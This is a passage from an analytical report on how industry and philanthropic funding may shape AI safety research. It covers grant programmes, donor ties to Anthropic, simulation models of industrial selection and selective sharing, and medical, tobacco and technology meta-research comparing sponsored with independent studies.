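In 2023, NSF started a safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, with philanthropic partners instead of a company. The partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, which NSF was to pass on to researchers seeking ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

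The subject is close to "safety by design", which Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. The donor had no AI product to sell and could wait, so a partnership like this can help fill a gap left by companies. NSF also distributed the donor's money itself, so researchers should not have needed the second agreement that Amazon's programme required. But the donor still helped decide what public research money would be spent on.

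### OpenAI's university consortium

OpenAI launched NextGenAI in March 2025 with 15 institutions, including MIT, Harvard and Oxford. It committed $50 million in research grants, computing and API access, an average of about $3.3 million per institution. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much would be cash. The money for computing and API access may return to OpenAI as payment for its own services.

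Most of the projects OpenAI described were about using AI rather than making it safe. Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, for instance, would use it to diagnose rare diseases faster, and Oxford to digitise old library texts. The consortium is therefore a better example of a company's wider ties with universities than of support for safety research. A university that gets its teaching tools, research money and computing from OpenAI has more to lose from a dispute with the company than a safety group with one small grant.

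The announcement described the projects but not the contracts, so readers can't tell from it who chose each project or whether OpenAI could review papers. A university could treat part of the money as a gift and part as sponsored research, so publication rules might differ even between projects on the same campus.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes closer to the separation that NSF arranged with Amazon. In February 2026, the British government said that over £27 million was available and that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies. A second round was due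 to open in the summer.

The institute runs the selection, and OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence the choices. The company therefore has much less control than it had over its earlier Superalignment grants, which it awarded directly. There are also many other backers, so a researcher who annoys OpenAI has less reason to fear losing the whole grant. The institute's scientists mentor the researchers it funds, so any pressure over method may be more likely to come from the government than from a company.

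The government describes the project as led by an expert advisory board, but its announcement doesn't explain how the 60 projects were chosen. One board member, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which isn't among the listed backers. Another, Zico Kolter, is listed only as a professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement omits that he joined the board of directors of OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, in August 2024 and has chaired the company's safety and security committee.

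This doesn't show that Kolter favoured OpenAI. He may not have scored any proposals, or may have stayed out of decisions that affected the company. Few people know as much as he does about both academic research and a frontier laboratory. But NSF wouldn't let Amazon even watch its reviews. The Alignment Project would be easier to trust if it published who scored the proposals and when advisers had to step aside, and if its announcements listed advisers' company posts next to their university ones.

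### Whether the philanthropists are independent

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have close personal or financial ties to Anthropic, so philanthropic funding does not necessarily free researchers from depending on AI companies. Many of these ties are public, and the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* collects several of them.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He also attends its board meetings as an observer, according to the article.

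Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and Anthropic has consistently come first in its ratings. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to roughly 1.7, which suggests that the graders are not simply favouring their funder's interests. The lower scores don't show whether Anthropic is really the best of a weak group or would have scored even lower if SaferAI had a different funder.

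Reliance on a few donors is a problem even without ties to a company. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, though it kept working by drawing on its savings. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may only reflect the timing of large grants. The founder of another safety organisation, Coordinal Research, described the field as having "effectively one big funder", but he wrote this after that funder had turned down his request for $1 million.

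The article gives $336 million as the amount that Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed to AI safety since 2017, but later gives the same figure as their spending on all causes since 2011. Its estimate that they provide 30–40% of AI safety funding therefore needs better evidence.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the concentration and published an appeal titled "AI safety and security need more funders." Karnofsky has also said that "a lot of our employees", apparently meaning Anthropic's, are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". In a field this small, a grantmaker that excluded everyone with friends at a company might exclude most of the people able to judge the research. The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had affected any grant.

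Having more donors would do more to reduce the concentration of funding than to reduce the field's dependence on Anthropic. In January 2026, all seven of the company's co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which depends on the value of its shares. They named no recipients. If a large part goes to AI safety, the field could have more donors but depend more on Anthropic's success.

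Philanthropic money is still independent in some useful ways. A foundation can support work that no company would pay for, and Open Philanthropy had no product that CHAI's results could reflect badly on. But if a donor has a stake in Anthropic, giving through a charity doesn't make their grant for a study of the company independent.

### Beyond the written terms

A researcher can feel pressure that isn't written in any contract. The Stanford Center for AI Safety would like companies to commit for three years, but companies renew their membership annually. Suppose a $300,000 membership pays for two doctoral students, and their professor has an idea for a study that might make the member's product look dangerous. Stanford's rules protect her right to do it. If she picks another topic because she is worried about losing next year's fee, she breaks no rule, and nobody else may ever know that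 she considered the study.

Conflict-of-interest rules are not much help here because they mainly cover a researcher's personal interests, such as shares or consulting fees. MIT (2017), for example, looks for financial interests that could "directly and significantly affect the design, conduct, or reporting of research". Such rules would apply to a professor who owned part of a company funding her research, but not to one who hoped the company would renew a grant to her laboratory. Authors also don't always declare the interests that the rules cover.

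Universities also publish their policies far more often than their contracts. Stanford's dean of research can approve publication delays longer than 90 days, and University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* also allows exceptions, so the policy doesn't show what a particular company obtained. Anyone who wants to know has to ask for the agreement. At a public university such as Oregon, they may get it under the state's public records law, although the company's trade secrets may be blacked out. Private universities such as Stanford and MIT usually don't have to release it, so access depends on the university or the company agreeing to do so.

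## How funding can shift a field without misconduct

Company money can change what a field concludes even if no researcher changes her work to protect her funding. The company only has to support people whose existing methods tend to produce results that suit it. Philosophers of science call this *industrial selection*, and they have studied a medical disaster and used several computer simulations to work out when it can happen.

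### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so many doctors believed that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent heart attacks. In 1989, a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. The drugs, which doctors had already prescribed widely, are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) ask how the research had gone so wrong.

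Researchers had disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the theory, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and the Harvard group judged them by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured arrhythmias instead, which took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded the researchers who measured arrhythmias. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

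Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry. But industry funding helped researchers like him publish more, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on the regulator's advisory panels. Researchers without company funding started measuring arrhythmias too. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without needing to corrupt anyone. They also built a model in which funding can't influence researchers, even unconsciously, because a sceptic could argue that it must have done so here.

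### Twenty researchers and a company

The model simulates a field of 20 researchers trying to find out whether patients do better with or without a drug. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. In each round, every researcher tests the option she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

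Researchers differ in how many trials they run and in how they measure success, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone still in the field. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

The company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time, which is over three percentage points above its true rate. Researchers normally run 50 to 100 trials a round, and funding adds 20 or 100 more. The funding doesn't change their methods or how they interpret evidence.

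Even the smaller amount makes the field less likely to reach the right answer, and the larger amount reduces the chance further. Differences in method cause some mistakes even when no company is involved. But if everyone uses the same method, the company can't favor researchers who use a particular one, so its money has no effect. Industrial selection therefore requires researchers with different methods, a system that rewards productive people, and a funder that can choose whom to support.

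### The same effect in round numbers

Suppose 100 researchers test AI models for some kind of harm, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use method A, which finds harm 60% of the time, and half use method B, which finds it 20% of the time. A company then funds the researchers who use method B, which lets them publish twice as many papers. Eventually a new generation replaces the whole field, and universities hire users of each method in proportion to the number of papers that method has produced.

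| | Method A papers | Method B papers | Papers reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Company doubles method B's output | 50 | 100 | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| New generation, funding continues | 33 | 133 | 47 of 167 (28%) |

In the last row, a third of the researchers use method A because a third of the earlier papers used it. The other two-thirds use method B and still publish two papers each.

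Nobody has changed a result, but someone who only counted papers might think AI models had become safer. If the company now stopped paying, the share of papers reporting harm would rise only to 33%, because most researchers would still use method B. If it kept paying, the share would fall closer to 20% with each generation.

The example doesn't show which method is right. If method A raises many false alarms, the company's money has made the literature more accurate. Researchers could settle the dispute over the heart drugs by counting deaths, but many AI harms are much harder to measure.

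### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead people without funding any research. In 1954, the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this *selective sharing* and model its effects.

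In one model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this at first. They test the treatments honestly and share every result with their contacts. Policymakers, who do no research, start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on real results, but only those that make the new treatment look worse. In many simulations, the scientists became over 99% confident that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

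The propagandist relies on studies that come out wrong by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, it will work less than half the time in about 26% of studies. Twenty scientists testing it would produce about five such studies a round. With 100 patients per study, the figure falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 patients to less than 0.1%.

Policymakers are therefore harder to mislead when they hear from more scientists, when studies are larger, and when the treatments differ more. Having more scientists in the field doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from.

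The tobacco industry also funded its own studies and published the favourable ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call *biased production*. In their model, this works best with tiny studies. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that the new treatment was better. But selective sharing is cheaper and often more effective, and critics can't dismiss the studies as industry-funded.

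A journalist who doesn't mean to mislead can have a similar but weaker effect. In the simulation, when the journalist always reported one study from each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random.

The policymakers in the model treat the studies the propagandist selects like any other evidence. Real policymakers may know that a company chose the studies, and discount them. Chance errors are probably a smaller problem in much AI testing, because researchers can cheaply send a chatbot thousands of questions. But a bigger sample won't correct a badly chosen set of questions, so industrial selection could still work. Selective sharing may be a greater risk in studies of how people use AI, which are expensive and therefore often small.

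### What the models leave out

The company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each researcher's method will affect the results, which no real company does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that the model's result depended on this assumption. In their model, the company learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists to fund. It sees the results of those it funds and becomes more likely to fund the ones whose results it likes. Half of its choices are random, so it doesn't commit too early to a scientist who produced a favourable result by luck.

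The company still pulled the field away from the truth, and did so more easily when scientists' methods varied more. It therefore doesn't need foresight, but this model gives it another advantage because only funded scientists do research. When the company is the only funder, it decides which evidence exists, and it can also afford to fund everyone.

In both models of industrial selection, scientists also never change their methods. But Winkle changed his, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that showed the heart drugs were harmful, though this correction came too late for many patients.

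Regulators can also limit which methods they accept. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that drug approval rules restrict industrial selection by reducing the variety of methods. Standard tests for AI models might do the same, but they would also reduce the variety that makes outside research useful as insurance.

All these models show only what could happen. Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing did delay action on smoking, but their evidence includes historians' work on the industry's internal documents as well as their own simulations. To show that industrial selection has occurred in AI safety, someone would need to know what methods researchers used before a company funded them, which applicants the company rejected, and how much more the successful ones published as a result. A list of grant winners contains only a small part of this information.

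### Public money and rival companies

Public funding can make industrial selection worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funded the most productive researchers. The agency favoured the people the company had already chosen, because the company's money had made them more productive. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's model, a funder that chose scientists at random also weakened the company's influence, although the company could still win if methods varied enough.

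The round-number example gives a similar result. Suppose the company has doubled the number of papers on method B, and a public agency can pay for another 50 papers.

| How the agency chooses | Papers reporting harm |
|---|---|
| It funds nothing | 50 of 150 (33%) |
| It funds those who publish most | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| It holds a lottery | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| It funds only method A | 80 of 200 (40%) |

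Funding only method A restores the original 40%, but the agency would have to know that method A deserved the help. To ignore company-funded work, it would need to know who had company funding, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that researchers' disclosures are unreliable. Most proposals for lotteries include a quality check before the draw, and if reviewers judge quality by publication record, the company's favourites will again have an advantage.

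Funding from rival companies may balance out on questions where their interests conflict. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. AI companies might similarly fund research into flaws in each other's models. But they have much less reason to fund research suggesting that nobody can yet build a frontier model safely.

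### Other ways companies influence research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial selection as one of several ways technology companies can influence research without fraud. Its examples come mostly from social media, especially Meta. The AI safety counterparts in the table are possibilities, not documented cases.

| Mechanism | What the company does | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
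|---|---|---|
| Burying internal research | Keeps evidence of harm private | A laboratory doesn't publish a worrying test result |
| Selective publishing | Publishes benefits and successful fixes | It reports the one defence that worked and omits those that failed |
| Design bias | Chooses measures or time periods that make harm hard to detect | It tests for a rare failure with too few attempts |
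| Selective funding | Supports researchers whose methods suit it | It funds groups whose tests rarely find serious problems |
| Industrial distraction | Funds accurate research on other causes of harm | It funds work on malicious users instead of its own design choices |
| Inhibiting independent research | Restricts data or threatens legal action | It suspends the accounts of people testing its model |
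| Selective access | Chooses its partners and approves their studies | It gives deeper access only to assessors it expects to be friendly |

The most plausible counterparts depend on control of a closed model, because outsiders can't repeat a company's internal tests or get the same access elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models have much less power to block independent tests. Selective funding is also plausible, since researchers test AI models in many different ways and companies can choose which grants to make.

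Industrial distraction is harder to apply. Coca-Cola funded research on exercise and obesity, much of which may be accurate. But when people already know that obesity is rising, stronger evidence for one cause gives them less reason to blame another. O'Connor and Freeborn show that even a perfectly rational person can come to blame sugary drinks less. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have similarly drawn attention to users' behaviour, for example by supporting research on labels that discourage people from sharing misinformation.

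If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, researchers could study how to identify such users or why the company released a model that would help them. If companies paid only for the first kind of research, the public might come to see misuse mainly as a problem of bad users. But research on misuse can also lead to changes in the product, such as better filters or more reliable refusals. Most alignment research looks for the fault in the model, so it is a poor way to shift blame to users.

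### When a company wants to find faults

The company in the example has so far preferred research that finds no harm. AI companies often want research that does find harm, because a fault they don't know about may hurt their customers or let attackers in. If the company doubled the output of method A instead of method B, the share of papers reporting harm would rise from 40% to 47%, and then to 52% after one new generation.

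How much a company wants to find a fault probably depends on whether it can afford to fix it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies can easily fix some problems they discover, or survive the cost of a recall. Asbestos companies and Exxon didn't disclose the harms they found, which they couldn't remedy without losing their profits. An AI company that finds a way around its chatbot's rules can often train the model to resist it. But the company has less reason to fund research that might show it should withdraw the model or abandon its whole method of training.

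Companies may also want to find a fault without wanting to publish it. An AI company could pay for the most demanding tests available, fix every fault they revealed and release none of the results. Its models would be safer, but outside researchers would not learn what had gone wrong, and another company might make the same mistake.

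## Studies that compare industry-linked with independent research

The simulations in the last section show how company money could shift a field's conclusions without anyone cheating. To check whether this happens, researchers sort published studies by who paid for them and compare the findings. Medical researchers have done this since at least the 1990s. Studies of technology research are newer, and most compare things such as how many authors have company ties or how often other researchers cite their work, rather than findings.

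### Drug trials and their sponsors

The broadest medical comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

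| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too uncertain to tell whether sponsored and independent studies differ. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

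Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap between sponsored and other studies. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, how well they kept track of patients or whether they reported only some of their outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks miss.

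The bias may lie in what a trial compares. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a well-run trial of this kind doesn't show doctors whether a rival's drug is better. Companies may also pay for large trials mainly when earlier studies have gone well. If so, part of the gap comes from better drugs rather than biased research. Cochrane's ratios can't separate these explanations.

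The degree of company involvement may matter too. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 409 trials with some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded entirely by companies and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding.

Some studies don't fit the pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a borderline difference that could be due to chance.

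*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or the substances that feed them. But only 11 of the trials had clearly independent funding, and seven of those (64%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 32 of the 40 sponsored trials (80%). The ratio of about 1.26 is close to Cochrane's figures, but 11 trials are far too few to confirm or rule out a difference of that size.

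### Reviews of second-hand smoke

The gap in tobacco research was much larger. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero, who is also one of the five authors of the Cochrane review, describes a 1998 study that she and Deborah Barnes did of 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Reviews make a useful comparison because their authors can all draw on much the same published studies. The reviews that found no harm were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco industry funding than those that found harm.

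Barnes and Bero found that only an author's affiliation with the tobacco industry was associated with a review finding no harm. They also scored each review's quality and recorded whether it was peer-reviewed, which health outcomes it covered and when it was published, but none of these was associated with its conclusion. They had expected the "no harm" reviews to be of poor quality and to come from conference proceedings without peer review.

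Two differences may explain why this gap is so much larger than the one in drug research. A trial's results limit what its authors can conclude, while the author of a review has more freedom to choose which studies to stress. Also, many drugs work, so an honest trial often gives a drug company the answer it wants. Tobacco companies could not count on that from honest research, because second-hand smoke does cause disease.

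Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which show how they got favorable research. In one case, they paid for a Japanese study to support their criticism of an influential 1981 paper that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. A tobacco industry law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the study under his name alone. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, reported that the consultant had left out data that didn't support the industry's argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

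The tobacco industry also steered research towards other subjects. It set up a Center for Indoor Air Research, which gave two kinds of grant. Scientific advisers reviewed one kind, and 70% of those projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed the other kind. Almost two-thirds of those projects were about second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Similarly, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects food companies sponsored in one sample looked at lack of exercise as a health risk, while 10% looked at highly processed food.

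A researcher's right to publish may not prevent any of this. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a tobacco industry-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. Defenders of such funding argue that academics keep the right to publish and final approval of the text. University policies on sponsored research focus on protecting those rights, but a company can also get the papers it wants by choosing whom to fund.

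### Company ties in AI ethics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of research. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists.

They listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The narrower measure counted only grants and awards to the professor. The wider one added jobs, internships, consulting and company money for the professor's own doctoral or postdoctoral training, however long ago. The table leaves out professors who had published too little information about themselves to be classified.

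| Professors | Grant or award from a company | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The best-known figure, 97%, leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers. The true share would be 65% if none of the 16 had a tie and 98% if all of them did. Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have had a grant or award. This suggests companies were funding AI researchers in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics. The figures don't show that companies singled out potential critics.

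Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 17 pieces they found on the ethics or social impact of AI, ten (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* overstates the scope of this small sample, citing it as 59% of the papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

The comparison with tobacco is more contentious than the counts. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that each industry began funding academics when public opinion turned against it. They say such funding can improve a company's image, influence universities' decisions, shape researchers' questions and identify academics who might support the company in public. They don't claim that technology companies intend all this, because no lawsuit has produced the kind of documents that exposed the tobacco industry. They also acknowledge that most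 people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a smoker's death.

Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison with tobacco partly for its emotional force. Academics who read early versions couldn't see how funding might sway research and trusted peer review to prevent it. Reminding them of tobacco made them more willing to consider the problem. But the comparison can also lead readers to assume that industry-funded AI researchers reach different conclusions, which the study hasn't shown. The tobacco evidence includes a measured difference between industry-funded and other reviews, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties to industry without comparing the conclusions of researchers who had them and those who didn't.

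A tie on the wider measure may mean very little. Mohamed Abdalla would count as tied because he discloses that he once interned at Google, but he still wrote one of the best-known criticisms of technology companies' funding. The four universities are also among the richest and most prominent in the field, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

### Disclosed and undisclosed ties in social media research

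Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, used a narrower definition with a time limit. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

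The researchers found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers. A reader who checked every affiliation, funding note and competing-interest statement could have identified ties in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a disclosable tie. They found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

Only 21% of authors had ties, but a paper counts as tied if even one of its authors is. If ties were spread at random, a paper with four authors would have at least one tied author about 61% of the time. But a small group of authors had most of the ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had funding from or collaborated with each company. The average total was 1.27 years per author and the maximum was 33, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years. Authors with six or more papers in the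 sample almost always had ties. This may be because companies seek out researchers who are already prominent, or because company data helps researchers become prominent, but the study does not establish which.

Editors were more likely than authors to have industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of them had a tie. None of these ties appeared in the published papers. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11% were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such cases among editors without ties.

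Critics can object that counting past co-authorship as a tie is too strict. Someone who wrote one paper with a Meta employee four years ago may never have received any money from the company, and co-writing is often the only way to get a platform's data, as it was for the academics who studied the 2020 American election with Meta. Collaboration was the most common type of tie, so counting only funding and employment would give a figure lower than 49%. The objection is stronger against calling these papers influenced than against asking for disclosure, because readers may well want to know that an author relies on a company for data, even if the company paid them nothing.

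The 49% figure includes some weak ties and also misses some strong ones. For editors, the researchers checked CVs as well as public funding records, and only 14% of the years of company funding they found appeared in the public records. They had no such check for authors. Unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting often leave no public trace.

The study compared topics, not findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the papers into five clusters by the sources they cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in the cluster on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the one on platform dynamics, such as how information spreads through a network. Their share was about as expected in the other three clusters, which covered mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis.

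This fits the worry that companies prefer research on users to research on their products. It also fits industrial selection, which could produce the same difference without any researcher changing subject. Two of the paper's authors, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Cailin O'Connor, had raised the worry in 2025, so they were testing their own idea. They say they can't show that funding caused the difference.

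### How 49% becomes 80%

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that 80% of the papers had an industry tie among their authors, editors or mostly anonymous peer reviewers. They call this share *industrial saturation*.

The researchers began with the 194 papers (66% of the total) that had a known tie through an author or an editor, which left 101 papers. To estimate how many of these had a reviewer with a tie, they used the 82 reviewers, across 49 papers, who had agreed to be named. About 30% of these reviewers had a tie recent enough to disclose. The researchers assumed that each of the other papers had two reviewers.

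If each reviewer has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that neither has one is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. So about 51% of the 101 papers would have at least one reviewer with a tie, adding about 51 papers to the 194. This simple calculation gives 83%. The published estimate is 79.9%, with a range from 74% to 85%.

The result depends on whether the 82 volunteers resemble the papers' other reviewers. Reviewers who sign their names may be more senior, and senior researchers in this field tend to have more industry ties. The table repeats the simple calculation with other rates.

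| Share of reviewers with a tie | Estimated saturation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 40% | 88% |

Even if no anonymous reviewer had a tie, two-thirds of the papers would still have one through an author or editor, so the 80% estimate is more robust than it looks. But a paper by five independent academics counts towards the 80% if one of its reviewers once worked with a Google employee, even if that reviewer recommended rejecting it.

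### Funding and citations at AI conferences

The other large study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and identifies each paper's funders from its acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of papers and industry supported 10%.

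| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with public or nonprofit money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers on social media with industry ties also got about twice as much attention from academics, policymakers and the news. We don't know how much of either difference came from the money. Companies may fund people whose work other researchers would have cited anyway, and these papers may introduce software or models that many others use.

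The study uses a different standard for high citation impact in each funding group. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages come from each group's h-index, the largest number h for which the group has h papers with at least h citations each. The 4,801 industry-funded papers have an h-index of 570, which is 12% of their total, and the 25,190 publicly funded papers have an h-index of 893, which is 4% of theirs. A publicly funded paper therefore needed 893 citations to count as high-impact, while an industry-funded one needed only 570.

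The study also found that papers in all three funding groups disproportionately cited work from their own group. It describes industry-funded research as insular because such papers cite other industry-funded work about two percentage points more than average, but this tendency was stronger in the other two groups. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 4.9 for publicly funded papers and about 5 for those without stated funding.

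Acknowledgements are a precise but incomplete source. Authors forget to thank funders, and free credits or computing time may not appear as funding. A paper written entirely by company staff may have no outside funder to thank, so it could count as unfunded. The data also end before ChatGPT had much effect on the field. The study is good evidence that authors acknowledged company money more often between 2016 and 2020. It doesn't compare what the papers found, so it can't show whether the money changed any results.

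### Results, topics and people in AI safety

None of these studies compares the findings of AI safety papers by who funded them, so none provides a figure like Cochrane's 1.27 for the field. The medical evidence makes it plausible that funding has some effect on AI safety findings, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be. Drug trials address a fairly standard question, and the answer the sponsor wants is usually clear. Safety researchers test different models for different faults in different ways, and a company may be glad to find a fault it can fix (see the previous section).

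A study comparing industry-linked with independent AI safety research would have to separate three explanations for any difference, which can look alike. Company money might change results, so that two teams with the same question reach different answers. It might change which topics researchers study. Or companies might choose researchers who were already different, such as unusually skilled ones.

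Industry-linked research can look biased simply because it covers different topics from independent research. Suppose tests for one kind of harm find a serious problem 20% of the time and tests for another kind find one 60% of the time, regardless of who funds the research. A group that mostly tests for the first kind will tend to report fewer serious problems, even if its work is unbiased.

| | Papers on harm 1 | Papers on harm 2 | Papers finding a serious problem |
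|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded | 75 | 25 | 30 of 100 |
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 50 of 100 |

Company-funded and independent researchers get the same results when they study the same harm. Company-funded researchers find fewer problems overall because few of their papers are on harm 2. Company money may be the reason so few are, but the way to address this is to fund more research on harm 2, not to check individual papers more strictly.

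Companies' choice of which researchers to fund could hide a bias as easily as create one. If companies fund the most skilled testers, company-funded papers might report more faults than independent ones, even if the funding discourages some of the worst findings. Differences in access have a similar effect. METR can examine checkpoints and monitoring records at OpenAI, so it may find faults that no academic with an ordinary account could. To isolate the effect of funding, researchers would have to compare teams with similar access, or the same team's work before and after it received funding.

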